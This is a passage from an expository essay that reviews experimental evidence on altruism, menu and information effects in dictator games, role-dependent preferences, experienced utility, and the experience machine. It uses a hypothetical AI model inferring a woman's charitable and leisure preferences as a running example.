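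To see why, suppose a dictator gives $2 when she can only give. She ends up with $8 and the other student with $7, whereas giving nothing would have left them with $10 and $5. Assume that she cares only about the two payoffs and that her preferences are strictly convex, meaning that she likes any mixture of two divisions more than the one she likes less, or more than both if she likes them equally. Now she can also take $1, which would leave her with $11 and the other student with $4. Suppose she likes this at least as much as giving $2. Keeping exactly $10 is a mixture of the two, a third of the way from $11 and $4 to $8 and $7, so she must like it more than giving $2. But she turned it down in order to give $2. So she must like taking $1 less than giving $2, and she should give $2 again. The argument works for any gift and any amount taken. Apart from ties, the formula with λ (the weight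 on the other person's welfare) and a penalty for inequality makes the same prediction.

A dictator with an odd preference, such as liking both taking $1 and giving $2 more than leaving the money alone, could be an exception to the argument. Such a preference would not explain why someone gives on the short menu but leaves the money alone on the longer one, because both menus included both options.

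No student played more than one version, however, so List's data show a difference between groups rather than a contradiction in any one person's choices. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 36% of students (71% minus 35%) would give on the first menu but not on the second. The true figure could be higher if some students would do the reverse, and the estimate is rough because the first group had only 24 dictators. Giving both menus to the same students might not give a reliable figure either, since someone who remembers giving $2 a minute ago may give it again just to look consistent.

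Before List, Bardsley (2008) ran a similar experiment in *Dictator game giving* and also found that an option to take could reverse people's generosity. He considered that giving may be an artefact of the experiment, because students work out what the experimenter seems to expect and do it. Alternatively, people's evaluation of an option may depend on what else is available. Bardsley thought his data favoured the first explanation.

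List's explanation combines elements of both. An experimenter has just given a student more money than another student received, and asks whether she would like to share it. Giving nothing is her most selfish option and feels like a refusal. When she can also take $5 from the other student, giving nothing becomes the middle option and looks neutral. List also points out that students around the world have given cash anonymously to strangers in these games, but hardly anyone does so outside them.

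### Whether the longer menu changes beliefs about ownership

A less damaging explanation is that a dictator who sees an option to take concludes that all the money is hers to divide. The longer menu would then have changed her beliefs about who owns the money, and her preferences could be the same in both games. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, tested this with 430 dictators from the general adult population of Denmark, who played over the internet and remained anonymous even to the experimenters. Each dictator started with 200 kroner and the recipient with 100. The share of dictators who gave was 74% when they could only give and 34% when they could also take up to 100 kroner.

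In two further versions, both players first earned 150 kroner by counting orange squares in a grid. They had done the same work for the same pay, so they had no good reason to doubt that their claims were equal. The share of givers still fell from 71% to 36% when taking was allowed, so confusion about ownership doesn't explain the effect. The use of students in a laboratory doesn't explain it either, because the fall was similar across sexes, ages and levels of education. A third of the Danes still gave when they could have taken, so List's 10% probably exaggerates how much giving disappears.

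Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out*, suspected that the game was too artificial to bring out people's ordinary preferences. They had 144 pairs of students in Brno play a version in which the recipient first decided whether to enter, much as someone decides whether to ask for help. When a random device decided instead, the option to take reduced the share of givers from 64% to 42%. When recipients decided for themselves, the share fell only from 50% to 43%.

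That would be good news for anyone who wants a stable measure of altruism, but the evidence for it is weak. The first drop is 15 percentage points larger than the second, with a standard error of 16 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The average transfer actually fell further when recipients chose to enter, by about 50 units of the experiment's currency compared with 38. (Part of both falls comes from selfish dictators, who could now take.)

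Abraham and Krčál's data on expectations are more informative. They asked dictators what they thought the recipient expected. In the games with random entry, dictators who could only give believed, on average, that recipients expected to receive 25 units, while those who could also take believed that recipients expected to lose 17. So adding the option to take seems to have changed what dictators regarded as normal behaviour, as List had proposed.

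So the Bradley-Terry model, which gives an option the same score whatever else is available, seems wrong for generosity. The options the woman's assistant lists could affect her choice in the same way. If it lists only ways of giving more to charity, an increase of £20 is the least she can do without refusing. If it also offers to cancel her existing donations, leaving them unchanged may seem generous enough.

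### Declining to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) kept the dictator's options the same and changed what she knew about them. She chose between A, which paid her $6, and B, which paid her $5. The other player's payoff depended on a coin toss the experimenters had made beforehand.

| Option | Dictator | Other player, if interests conflict | Other player, if interests agree |
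|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the plain version of the game, the dictator knew that interests conflicted. Choosing B then says something definite about λ. B is worth 5 + 5λ to her and A is worth 6 + λ, so she chooses B only if

5 + 5λ > 6 + λ, which means λ > 0.25.

In the hidden version, she did not know how the coin had landed, but she could find out for free by clicking a button. If she doesn't look, the other player gets $3 on average from either option. A is then worth 6 + 3λ and B is worth 5 + 3λ, so she should choose A whatever her λ. If she looks and her λ is above 0.25, she will choose B when interests conflict (5 + 5λ) and A when they agree (6 + 5λ), for an average of 5.5 + 5λ. Looking therefore improves her expected result by

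(5.5 + 5λ) − (6 + 3λ) = 2λ − 0.5,

which is positive whenever λ is above 0.25. For someone with a λ of 1, the click is worth $1.50. If her λ is between −0.25 and 0.25, she will choose A either way and has no reason to look or not to look. (Below −0.25 she would want to look, in order to hurt the other player.) Someone who declines to look therefore has a λ no higher than 0.25.

Larson and Capra's (2009) comment, also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, lists the original results beside those of their replication. In the plain version, 74% of dictators chose the equal split, which puts their λ above 0.25. So at most 26% should have declined to look in the hidden version, but about half did. When interests conflicted in that version, only 37% of dictators chose the equal split. Everyone who hadn't looked took the $6, while three-quarters of those who had looked chose the equal split.

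Dana and colleagues also compared different groups of people, so the contradiction is between proportions of people, not within one person. But a better formula for welfare would not remove it. Adding a penalty for inequality solved the problem with λ on the Lambda Slider, but it cannot do so here. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser cares only about payoffs and prefers $5 each to $6 and $1 (her own payoff first), but prefers $6 and $5 to $5 and $1. She gains from knowing which choice she faces. If the groups were alike, about a quarter of people would share when they saw the payoffs but decline to see them when given the option.

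Larson and Capra's design makes it less likely that some dictators left the other player's payoffs hidden just to avoid clicking or to finish sooner. Their dictators had to open either a folder that revealed those payoffs or one that did not, so both choices took the same effort and time. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Just over half of the dictators opened the folder that kept the payoffs hidden, and all of them took the $6. When interests conflicted, 22% chose the equal split, compared with 78% in the plain version.

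Only 27 dictators took part across all of Larson and Capra's conditions and, awkwardly, most of those who looked and found a conflict took the $6 anyway. The share of people who look also varies a good deal with the set-up, and in some experiments most people look. The claim that people use ignorance as an excuse seems well supported, but how many do so is much less certain.

The amount of information the assistant volunteers can therefore affect the answer it gets. Suppose it asks the woman whether she would like to read what £250 would do for a family before she decides, and she says no and keeps the money. Her refusal suggests a low λ. If the assistant had shown her the same facts without asking, she might have given the money and appeared to have a higher λ. But she preferred not to read them, which is a reason not to simply treat the better-informed answer as her real one.

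### Answering as a payer, an official or anyone at all

The woman said that a tenth of her money should go to strangers, then refused when the assistant offered to send a tenth of her pay. The first section treated this as a violation of procedure invariance. But she may have taken the first question to be about what people on her income ought to give, and the offer to be about her own pay this month. If so, her two responses don't contradict each other.

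Health economists have tried to list the roles such questions can assign. An earlier framework by Paul Dolan and colleagues separated questions about oneself, about other people and about both. Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-thinking “the different perspectives that can be used when eliciting preferences in health”*, consider this too coarse. They distinguish who uses a treatment, who pays for it and who assesses its value, which gives five kinds of preference.

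| Kind of preference | The respondent's roles | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | User, payer, assessor | What would you pay to cure an illness you have? |
| Non-use | Payer, assessor | What would you pay to cure an illness that nobody close to you will get? |
| Proxy | Assessor | What would the patients pay to be cured? |
| Social | One of the payers, assessor | As an official deciding for the population, what should everyone pay for the cure? |
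| Socially inclusive personal | One of the users, one of the payers, assessor | What should everyone pay for a treatment that you and others need? |

Under Dolan's framework, the non-use and proxy questions would count as social because the respondent is not the patient. Tsuchiya and Watson call a preference social when the respondent judges as a decision maker rather than as a private individual. They also distinguish five contexts, depending on whether people are already ill and what kind of risk they face, and arrive at 23 possible perspectives.

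Risk matters because a phrase like "5% of 1,000 people will fall ill" can mean several things. It could mean that exactly 50 people will fall ill, though nobody knows which 50, that each person has a separate 5% chance, or that there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 will fall ill. The expected number of people who fall ill is 50 in each case. But the first case involves inequality without risk to the total, the second involves both risk and inequality, and the third involves risk without inequality. If a survey doesn't specify which case applies, researchers can't tell from the answers whether respondents dislike risk or inequality.

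A single λ can easily explain some differences between private and public answers. Suppose the woman's λ for strangers is one in a million, and that money does the poor three times as much good as it does her or other taxpayers. She will not donate £100, because the recipient's gain is worth almost nothing to her. But she may vote for a tax that takes £100 from each of a million people, including her, and gives it to the poor. After subtracting the other taxpayers' losses, the tax does other people about £200 million worth of good. With a λ of one in a million, that is worth £200 to her, which is more than the £100 she pays. She supports the tax but not the donation because the tax also transfers everyone else's £100.

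Other differences are harder to reconcile because the role is supposed to change the weights themselves. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences, which guide what she actually does, from her ethical preferences, which she has when she takes an impartial view. He proposed to find the impartial view by having her choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. With two people whose incomes are a and b, she would choose the division with the highest value of

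½v(a) + ½v(b),

where v is the utility she gets from an income. Both people have the same weight, so λ is 1 however selfish she is in private. A veil question therefore cannot tell an assistant how much a stranger's welfare counts for her, since it sets the answer to 1 in advance. If she cares only about her own prospects, it measures how much she dislikes risk.

Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2018), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, tested whether people treat the veil as just a gamble. They gave 92 students in Xiamen forty pairs of problems. In one problem of each pair, a student chose two incomes, say 20 and 70, and had a 50% chance of getting either one, while another participant got the other. The matching problem offered the same range of gambles but involved no other participant. A student who cared only about her own prospects would choose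 the same numbers in both.

On average, the students chose similarly in both roles, so a comparison of two separate groups would have found no effect of the role. But individual students differed widely. About 33% had a stronger taste for equal incomes behind the veil than for equal outcomes in the gamble, and 28% had a weaker one. Another 17% made indistinguishable choices in the two roles, and the remaining 22% differed in ways that Heufer and colleagues could not rank. Most students chose consistently enough within each role for a utility function to fit their choices, so many had two functions, one for each role.

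People's preferences over income distributions can also change when they will receive one of the incomes themselves. Heufer and colleagues describe experiments by Stefan Traub and others in which participants ranked twelve income distributions for a society of five people, once as an outside planner and once as someone who would receive one of the incomes, in varying order. Only about a quarter kept the same preferences in both roles.

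In a study with a broader sample and larger stakes, the differences between roles run mostly in one direction. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, surveyed 300 people chosen to reflect the British population. Participants read descriptions of five lives, from someone who loves their job, family and sport to someone too ill to work or see friends. In a medical scenario, they chose between one of the middling lives for certain and a gamble between a better life and a worse one. They then made similar choices as policymakers, with the gamble replaced by a policy that would benefit some people and harm others. Cooper and colleagues reminded them that the policy would affect them too, although they didn't yet know how.

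When death was not among the possible outcomes, 73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk for themselves. The median participant counted a drop to the worse life as 2.2 times as important as a rise to the better one in the medical choices, and 4.0 times as important in the policy choices. People who were more cautious for themselves were also more cautious for society, with a correlation of 0.62, so people draw on some of the same attitudes in both roles.

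It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the role, because the setting also changed from medicine to policy and the personal choices always came first. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may also be careful when choosing for others because they are unsure what others want. Heufer and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because the odds and the money were identical in both roles, but it involved small sums and students.

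The difference matters for policy, whatever causes it. Average life satisfaction in the UK is 7.45 out of 10. Cooper and colleagues calculated the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. It is 6.99 using average utilities from the personal choices and 6.53 using those from the policy choices. People's answers as policymakers therefore imply that they would give up about twice as much average satisfaction for complete equality as their personal answers imply. Cooper and colleagues leave the choice between the two as an ethical question, and more data from either role would not answer it.

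### When choosing is part of the outcome

People who choose this way could still have a utility function, because the axioms don't require a person to care only about payoffs. She may also care about following a norm, or about not being the kind of person who takes from strangers. Keeping $10 when she could have taken more is then a different outcome from keeping $10 when the only alternative was to share.

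A small example shows how much this reply can explain. A dictator might give the other student's payoff no weight but feel $1.50 worse if she chooses the most selfish option on the menu. When she can only give, keeping everything is worth $8.50 to her and giving 50 cents is worth $9.50, so she gives. When she can also take $1, taking it is worth $9.50 and leaving the money alone is worth $10, so she leaves it. When she can take up to $5, she does best by taking $4.50, as List's median dictator did. Her aims are the same in all three cases, but an observer who looked only at payoffs would count her as a giver in the first and a taker in the third. The example doesn't explain why some dictators gave much more than 50 cents, but other norms might. Similarly, guilt that depends on knowing about the harm would explain why people avoid finding out about it.

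If feelings about choosing count, however, an assistant can learn much less from choices. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, write a person's utility as U(X, x), where X is the menu and x is the option she picks from it. Her choice shows that x was at least as good as the other options on that menu, but not whether she would rather have faced a different menu. Adding any number W(X) to the utility of every option on a menu leaves her choices the same, because it changes each option's utility equally. If the woman always gives £5 when a collector comes to the door, that doesn't show whether she is glad he came or wishes he hadn't.

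If each menu can have its own ranking, what the assistant learns from one menu need not apply to the next. This is also a practical problem, because ten options make 1,013 different menus of two or more.

Letting her choose between menus, for instance by offering her money to avoid the collector, doesn't always solve this problem. Bernheim and colleagues explain why with an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She is selfish and would love someone else to give her all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits it equally. If someone offers to take over the decision and give her everything, she turns the offer down and splits the money, because accepting would also make her responsible.

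An earlier version of the same paper puts Norma's problem in a formula. Bernheim and colleagues give each option an ordinary utility u and a degree of virtue v, and subtract a penalty for falling short of the most virtuous option available:

U(X, x) = u(x) − [highest v on the menu − v(x)].

Suppose having all the money gives Norma a u of 10 and half of it a u of 5, and that sharing is 7 points more virtuous. If she decides, sharing is worth 5 and keeping everything is worth 10 − 7 = 3, so she shares. If someone simply gives her everything, there is no more virtuous option and she gets 10. Her choices always maximise u + v, and no choice she makes can separate the two. (This formula alone would not produce List's results, because an option to take leaves the most virtuous option as it was.)

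Bernheim and colleagues try to separate them by asking people how they expect to feel. In an online experiment, 2,740 participants considered dividing money with a partner themselves, having a computer divide it, or opting out of the decision. For each option, they reported the guilt, pride, happiness, financial satisfaction and other feelings they expected. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them, then compared the same division of money when the participant chose it and when the computer did.

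People were better off with a given division when the computer chose it without mentioning an alternative than when they chose it themselves, especially if the division was unequal. Their choices therefore overstated how much they wanted equality, and could even suggest that someone wanted the computer to assign the equal division when she would have preferred the unequal one. Guilt explains only part of this, because people who chose the more equal division themselves expected to feel prouder but less happy and less satisfied overall. The advantage of having the computer choose an unequal division also disappeared when people learned what else it could have picked, so knowing about a more lucrative option seems to have been unpleasant in itself.

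The method depends on people predicting their feelings accurately, and on those feelings capturing everything that matters to them. Norma's guilt may also be more than a burden that a helpful third party should remove. If she feels guilty because she thinks she ought to share, giving her all the money satisfies her wish but goes against her principle. Bernheim and colleagues assess well-being by what people desire, and the method gives guilt the weight it has in people's choices. But it cannot determine whether Norma would want someone acting for her to respect her guilt.

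An assistant that donates on someone's behalf is in the position of that third party. If the woman approves each donation on her screen, her choices partly reflect how it feels to refuse, and she may want the assistant to give less when it acts without asking. But in surveys about matters such as retirement savings, Bernheim and colleagues found that people expected to benefit more from measures to improve their own behaviour when taking part was voluntary than when it was compulsory. People would be relieved to have someone else make some decisions but would resent it for others, so designers would have to find out which decisions people want to hand over before using their own choices as instructions.

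## What people say about enjoyment and the aims they pursue

The assistant also has to judge how well the woman's evenings go. She enjoys films and wants to speak Portuguese, so how well an evening or a year has gone depends on whether the assistant counts her enjoyment, her progress in Portuguese, or both.

Suppose a woman spent a hundred evenings last year in a Portuguese class. Ninety-nine were dull, and if asked at the time how she felt, she would have said 3 out of 10. The last was a dinner with wine and singing, which she would have rated 9. If she had watched films instead, she would have rated every evening 6, so the class gave her about half as much momentary enjoyment as films would have. She remembers the class fondly because she mostly thinks of the dinner. Asked in a survey how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, she says 6, but that answer depends more on her rent than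 on the class. Her aim was to speak Portuguese, and she still can't speak it well enough for a waiter in Lisbon to understand her. She doesn't know this because her teacher flatters everyone.

An assistant that maximised her momentary enjoyment would book films. One that went by her memories would sign her up for the same class again, one that went by her satisfaction with life might look for a cheaper flat, and one that served her aim would have to find her another teacher.

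### Repeating the longer pain

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate two meanings of utility that economists had tended to merge. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels, which is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant in the eighteenth century when he used "utility" to refer to pleasure and pain. Modern economists usually mean decision utility, the value of an option as inferred from choices. In one example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility but very different experienced utility.

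People with normal memories can make a similar mistake. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Half did the short trial first. Later the experimenter told them they would have to repeat one of the trials and let them choose which. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, yet 69% chose to repeat it, as did 65% of a second group of 37.

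Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Twenty-one of the 32 participants had recorded a clear drop in pain during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale that ran to 14. If their worst moment came at 60 seconds, the peak-end average was 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. They should therefore remember the long trial as less painful, even though it added half a minute of pain at around 6.5. Seventeen of the 21 chose the long trial, compared with only five of the eleven whose pain had not clearly dropped.

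Other explanations fit less well. All the participants pulled their hands out as soon as they could, so they were not hoping to endure more. They felt more relief after the short trial, and most could correctly say which trial was longer. In unpublished experiments, people who saw descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always picked the short one.

The same rule predicted how patients in a Toronto hospital remembered a colonoscopy. Their overall rating of the pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which varied widely. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and it improved their ratings of the whole procedure. It isn't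 obvious whether this did them a disservice. The extra minute may be worth it if a milder memory brings a patient back for an examination she needs, a benefit that was absent in the cold-water experiment.

These episodes were short, people mostly had something done to them, and none mixed pleasure with pain, so the same rule may not describe how the woman would remember a hundred evenings.

Kahneman and colleagues also work out what a person should maximise if experience is all that counts. They impose three conditions. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad changes nothing, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. It follows that

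total utility = the sum over time of v(how good each moment feels),

where v never decreases as the feeling improves and equals zero for a neutral moment. (Strictly, the sum is an integral.) By this standard the class, with ninety-nine dull evenings and one good one, comes out far behind films.

The third condition may seem false, because whether she would enjoy a strenuous walk this afternoon more than a book depends on whether she played tennis this morning. Kahneman and colleagues reply that if the tennis tired her, the walk will feel worse, so the walk's score already reflects the tennis. That answers the objection about tiredness, but the formula also gives the same total to a life that goes from misery to joy and one that goes from joy to misery, if their moments have the same scores. Many people would prefer the first life, and their reason can't be that its moments feel better. Mitrouchev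 (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems both with the third condition and with treating order as irrelevant.

Kahneman and colleagues apply total utility only where someone has already judged that experience is the right standard, so they do not claim that people should always maximise it. Experience is plausibly the right standard for holding a hand in cold water, but it may not be for taking an evening class.

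### Choosing the option that would make one less happy

Researchers can test whether people use happiness as their standard by asking which option they would choose and which they think would make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked both questions of 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 adults and 633 students at Cornell University. In one scenario, a job paying $80,000 allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while a job paying $140,000 allowed about six. Across thirteen such scenarios, people 83% of the time said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier.

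Carelessness alone does not explain the other 17% of answers, because careless errors should go in each direction about equally often. In the question about sleep, 12% of the Denver patients chose the higher salary while expecting to be happier with more sleep, and only 1% did the reverse. An earlier, longer version of the paper, *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), reports that people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness in all seven scenarios that set money against something else. The researchers also included a choice between a slice of apple and a slice of orange, where they expected no gap between choices and predicted happiness, and found almost none.

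Someone who answers both questions in a row may assume that the researchers want two different answers, or may make the answers match to look sensible. To check for these effects, Benjamin and colleagues asked other students only one of the two questions at first. The table compares the results, leaving out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Option | Chose it, expecting the other to be happier | Expected it to be happier, chose the other | Chose it (asked only this) | Expected it to be happier (asked only this) |
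|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher salary, less sleep | 23% | 1% | 66% | 46% |
| Saving $500 by missing a family gathering | 12% | 5% | 26% | 14% |
| Boring internship that helps one's career | 35% | 3% | 50% | 61% |
| Selective but isolated college | 22% | 3% | 71% | 84% |
| Apple instead of orange | 2% | 3% | 49% | 44% |

The preference for money holds up in the first two rows. The internship and the college look like the clearest cases of people giving up happiness for an aim, but only when the same students answer both questions. When separate groups answered (last two columns), more students expected to be happier with the boring internship than would have chosen it, and the same was true of the selective college. The separate groups were small, around a hundred students per question, and Benjamin and colleagues consider their main findings robust across both designs. Still, part of the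 gap in these two scenarios probably comes from asking both questions together. A student asked only about happiness may count a good career as part of a happy life, but if the next question is about choice, she may treat the career as separate.

In the scenarios, some people also chose fun over duty even though they expected duty to make them happier. The Denver patients imagined that, on their way to a concert, they saw a truck hit a parked car and drive off. Twelve per cent would have driven on although they expected to be happier if they stopped to report it, while 7% would have stopped although they expected to be happier at the concert.

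### Which aims explain the gap

Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, including their health, their social status and their family's happiness. They then estimated how much each aspect influenced choices. Leaving out the smaller terms, the result was

pull towards an option ≈ 0.46 × own happiness + 0.12 × sense of purpose + 0.08 × control over one's life + 0.08 × family's happiness + 0.06 × social status.

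People rated each aspect on a seven-point scale, and the pull is measured in steps on a six-point scale from definitely choosing one option to definitely choosing the other. One step more happiness therefore counted for about as much as four steps more purpose, and for more than one step more of each of the other four aspects combined (0.34). But for the internship, happiness had a weight of 0.27, while the same four aspects added up to 0.61, with family and purpose having the largest weights of the four.

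An aim can also matter because achieving it makes people happy. When Benjamin and colleagues left happiness out of the calculation, the weight on purpose rose from 0.12 to 0.21 and the weight on health rose from zero to 0.07, while the weight on status barely changed. If these estimates reflect cause and effect, students wanted health only because it would make them happier, status for its own sake, and purpose for both reasons.

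Imprecise answers could make purpose seem to matter in its own right even if it matters only because it makes people happy. If students reported their expected happiness inaccurately, their ratings of purpose would reflect some of the happiness that their happiness ratings missed. To estimate the inaccuracy, the researchers had 230 of the students take the survey twice. Correcting for it raised the weight of happiness to 0.59, but purpose still had a weight of 0.13.

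The exact weights are much less certain than the finding that they aren't zero. In one version of the survey, students went through all the scenarios three times, first to choose, then to predict their happiness, and finally to rate the other aspects. The weight of happiness fell to 0.31, and with one ordering of the aspects, the weight of purpose was 0.27. An assistant that copied these weights would value a sense of purpose either a quarter as much as happiness or nearly as much, depending on the questionnaire's layout.

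A person who always chooses the happier option in such a survey may choose differently if the trade-off changes. Some of the Denver patients imagined being an artist who could either earn $40,000 a year and become famous after death, or earn more from work that nobody would remember. The researchers tested four higher salaries, from $42,000 to $100,000. At $42,000, only 3% chose against their expected happiness. At $80,000, 17% did, and 24% did so for at least one of the four salaries.

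### Trading happiness for health, money and family

In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between imaginary lives, one happier and the other better in income, physical health, family, career success or education. One choice was between the life of Justin, who is in poor health but feels cheerful most days and rates his happiness at 8 out of 10, and a healthier but less happy life. On average, respondents preferred happiness to every other good except health.

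Few people always put happiness first, which the averages don't show. According to the World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, 13.7% of respondents who read brief descriptions chose the happier life in all five comparisons, and 4.2% chose the other good in all five. With longer descriptions, the figures were 17.4% and 4.9%. So about four-fifths chose happiness in some comparisons and something else in others, as one would expect from people who want several things and trade them off against one another. People choosing at random would also mostly give mixed answers, but only about 3% of them would choose happiness all five times.

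Adler and colleagues also compared kinds of happiness, and people preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives. This is compatible with the Denver results, even though patients there chose against their expected happiness more often (17% of the time) than against their expected life satisfaction (11%). When people predict how satisfied they will be with their lives, they may already be counting their career and family, so the prediction matches their choices closely. They can still prefer good feelings when they have to choose between those and life satisfaction.

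Answers also vary with who is asked. According to a summary of the study, LSE's *Would you choose to be happy*, richer people generally preferred money to happiness. One speculative explanation in the summary is that people who got rich and found it disappointing would rather pretend that happiness doesn't matter than question their goal. A follow-up, *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), asked 4,000 people to trade happiness against health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones.

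People may be healthy because they already valued health and looked after it, or they may prefer whatever kind of life they already know. The difference matters to an assistant because, under the second explanation, how much happiness someone would give up for health would change once the assistant had made her healthier. The debate about the best-known thought experiment on happiness also concerns whether people are attached to what they already have.

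### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, published in 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Would she plug in for life? The argument that philosophers usually draw from the case has three premises and a conclusion:

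1. The machine would give you better experiences than your real life, and you would not know that they were unreal.
2. If good experiences were all you wanted, you would plug in.
3. You would not plug in.
4. So you want something besides good experiences.

Nozick suggested that, besides enjoyment, people want to do certain things rather than just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality. John Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* similarly argues that people want actual love, success and respect, and would not settle for the illusion of having them even if they could never tell the difference. The woman whose teacher flatters her has such an illusion, because she enjoys a success she only believes she has.

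A defender of the view that people want only pleasure might answer that someone who refuses the machine does so because the thought of a false life upsets her now. Harsanyi replies to this kind of argument that a fan is pleased when her team wins only because she already wanted it to win. Similarly, the thought of a false life would not upset someone who cared only about how her life felt.

The conclusion is about what people want, so a philosopher who thinks only pleasure makes a life go well can accept it and add that people sometimes want things that do them no good. But the relevant question for an AI system that is supposed to pursue people's preferences is what they want.

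The second premise is the weak one, because people might refuse the machine for other reasons. They may be reluctant to leave the life they have, or they may not believe that the machine would work. Let e be how much better experiences are inside the machine than outside, r the importance a person attaches to reality, s her attachment to her present life and d her doubts about the story. She refuses to plug in if

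r + s + d > e.

Her refusal shows that the three together outweigh the better experiences. By itself it doesn't show that r is above zero.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a reversed version. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along, because of a mistake, and that they could now disconnect. Attachment to one's present life now favours the machine, and so does doubt about what is outside, so a student should stay connected if

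e + s + d > r.

Nearly nine in ten of the students who read that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison would have stayed. About half of those who read that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco would have stayed, as would about half of those who read nothing about their real lives.

The prison version shows only that most people wouldn't choose reality however bad it was, and Nozick's argument doesn't require that they would. The Monaco version is more informative because disconnecting offers both a real life and, presumably, a more enjoyable one, so neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure explains why half the students stayed. Something else must have outweighed both, and the obvious candidate is attachment to the life they knew. Reality may still have mattered to those students, since the result shows only that r was smaller than s + d for them. The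 students who chose Monaco may have done so for the money rather than for reality.

Dan Weijers, another philosopher, tried to remove the attachment and the doubts. In a study published in 2014, he first gave people a version close to Nozick's, and more than four in five refused to plug in. Roughly a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as that the machine might break down. He then wrote a version about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his time connected to the machine and half in real life, so that neither option was the status quo. Respondents decided which would be better for the stranger from then on, and a small majority chose the machine.

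Disbelief accounts for some refusals to enter the experience machine, and attachment to one's present life probably accounts for more. Yet nearly half of Weijers's respondents chose reality for a stranger who would have felt better in the machine and had as much of a life to lose there as in reality. This is better evidence for a preference for reality than the refusals Nozick relied on, although it comes from a minority. But the last version both removed the status quo and had people choose for somebody else, and people may care more about a stranger's comfort than about his aims. Someone could therefore choose the machine for the stranger and refuse it herself without being attached to the status quo.

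That attachment is not necessarily a bias, either. A student who stays in the machine rather than move to Monaco may be thinking of her mother and her friends. If the story is true, they are not real, but she loves them. Loyalty to particular people is an aim like any other, and it should depend on whose life one has been living. It does complicate a utility function over lives, which would have to include where she started, because she would prefer to keep whichever of the two lives she started in.

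### When choosing less happiness is a mistake

If the woman expects to enjoy films more but chooses to study Portuguese, she has not contradicted herself. She may value an evening by how much she enjoys it plus how much Portuguese she learns, and a utility function can easily represent that. An assistant that treated every such choice as an error would be putting her enjoyment in place of what she wants.

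In the cold-water experiment, by contrast, the longer trial served none of the participants' aims. They wanted less pain, and people who saw the two trials described side by side picked the shorter one, so participants who chose the longer trial went against their own standard. In the surveys, few people thought they had done this. Benjamin and colleagues report that only 7% of the Cornell students who had chosen against their expected happiness called the choice a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret it.

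Some of these choices may reflect weakness of will. Benjamin and colleagues also asked many respondents what they would want themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases the answer differed from what they expected to choose. For example, a student might expect to stay up late with her friends but wish she would go to bed. Weakness of will doesn't account for the influence of other aims, however. When the researchers excluded these cases, purpose carried more weight.

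The preference for money is harder to judge. *Ecological Engineering* argues that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, partly because they underestimate how quickly they get used to things, and so they choose badly. On this view, people pursue income because they expect too much happiness from it. That may well explain many choices, but it can't explain the ones Benjamin and colleagues found, where people chose the money even though they expected to be less happy. Someone who wrongly believes that a bigger salary will make her happier, and chooses it, would count among the 83% whose answers agreed, so agreement between the two answers doesn't prove that the choice was a good one.

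The psychologist Christopher Hsee and others have proposed a different error, which Benjamin and colleagues mention as an alternative to their own interpretation. When people deliberate, they give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they expect to feel. If so, the woman who takes the job with less sleep may not have an aim that the salary serves. She may just find $140,000 easier to justify than a good night's rest. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a survey that records only her choice and her expected happiness. Asking what the money is for would help. If she wants to send her sister to university, she is willing to sleep less for that aim. If she can't name anything, her choice looks more like the mistake in the cold-water experiment.

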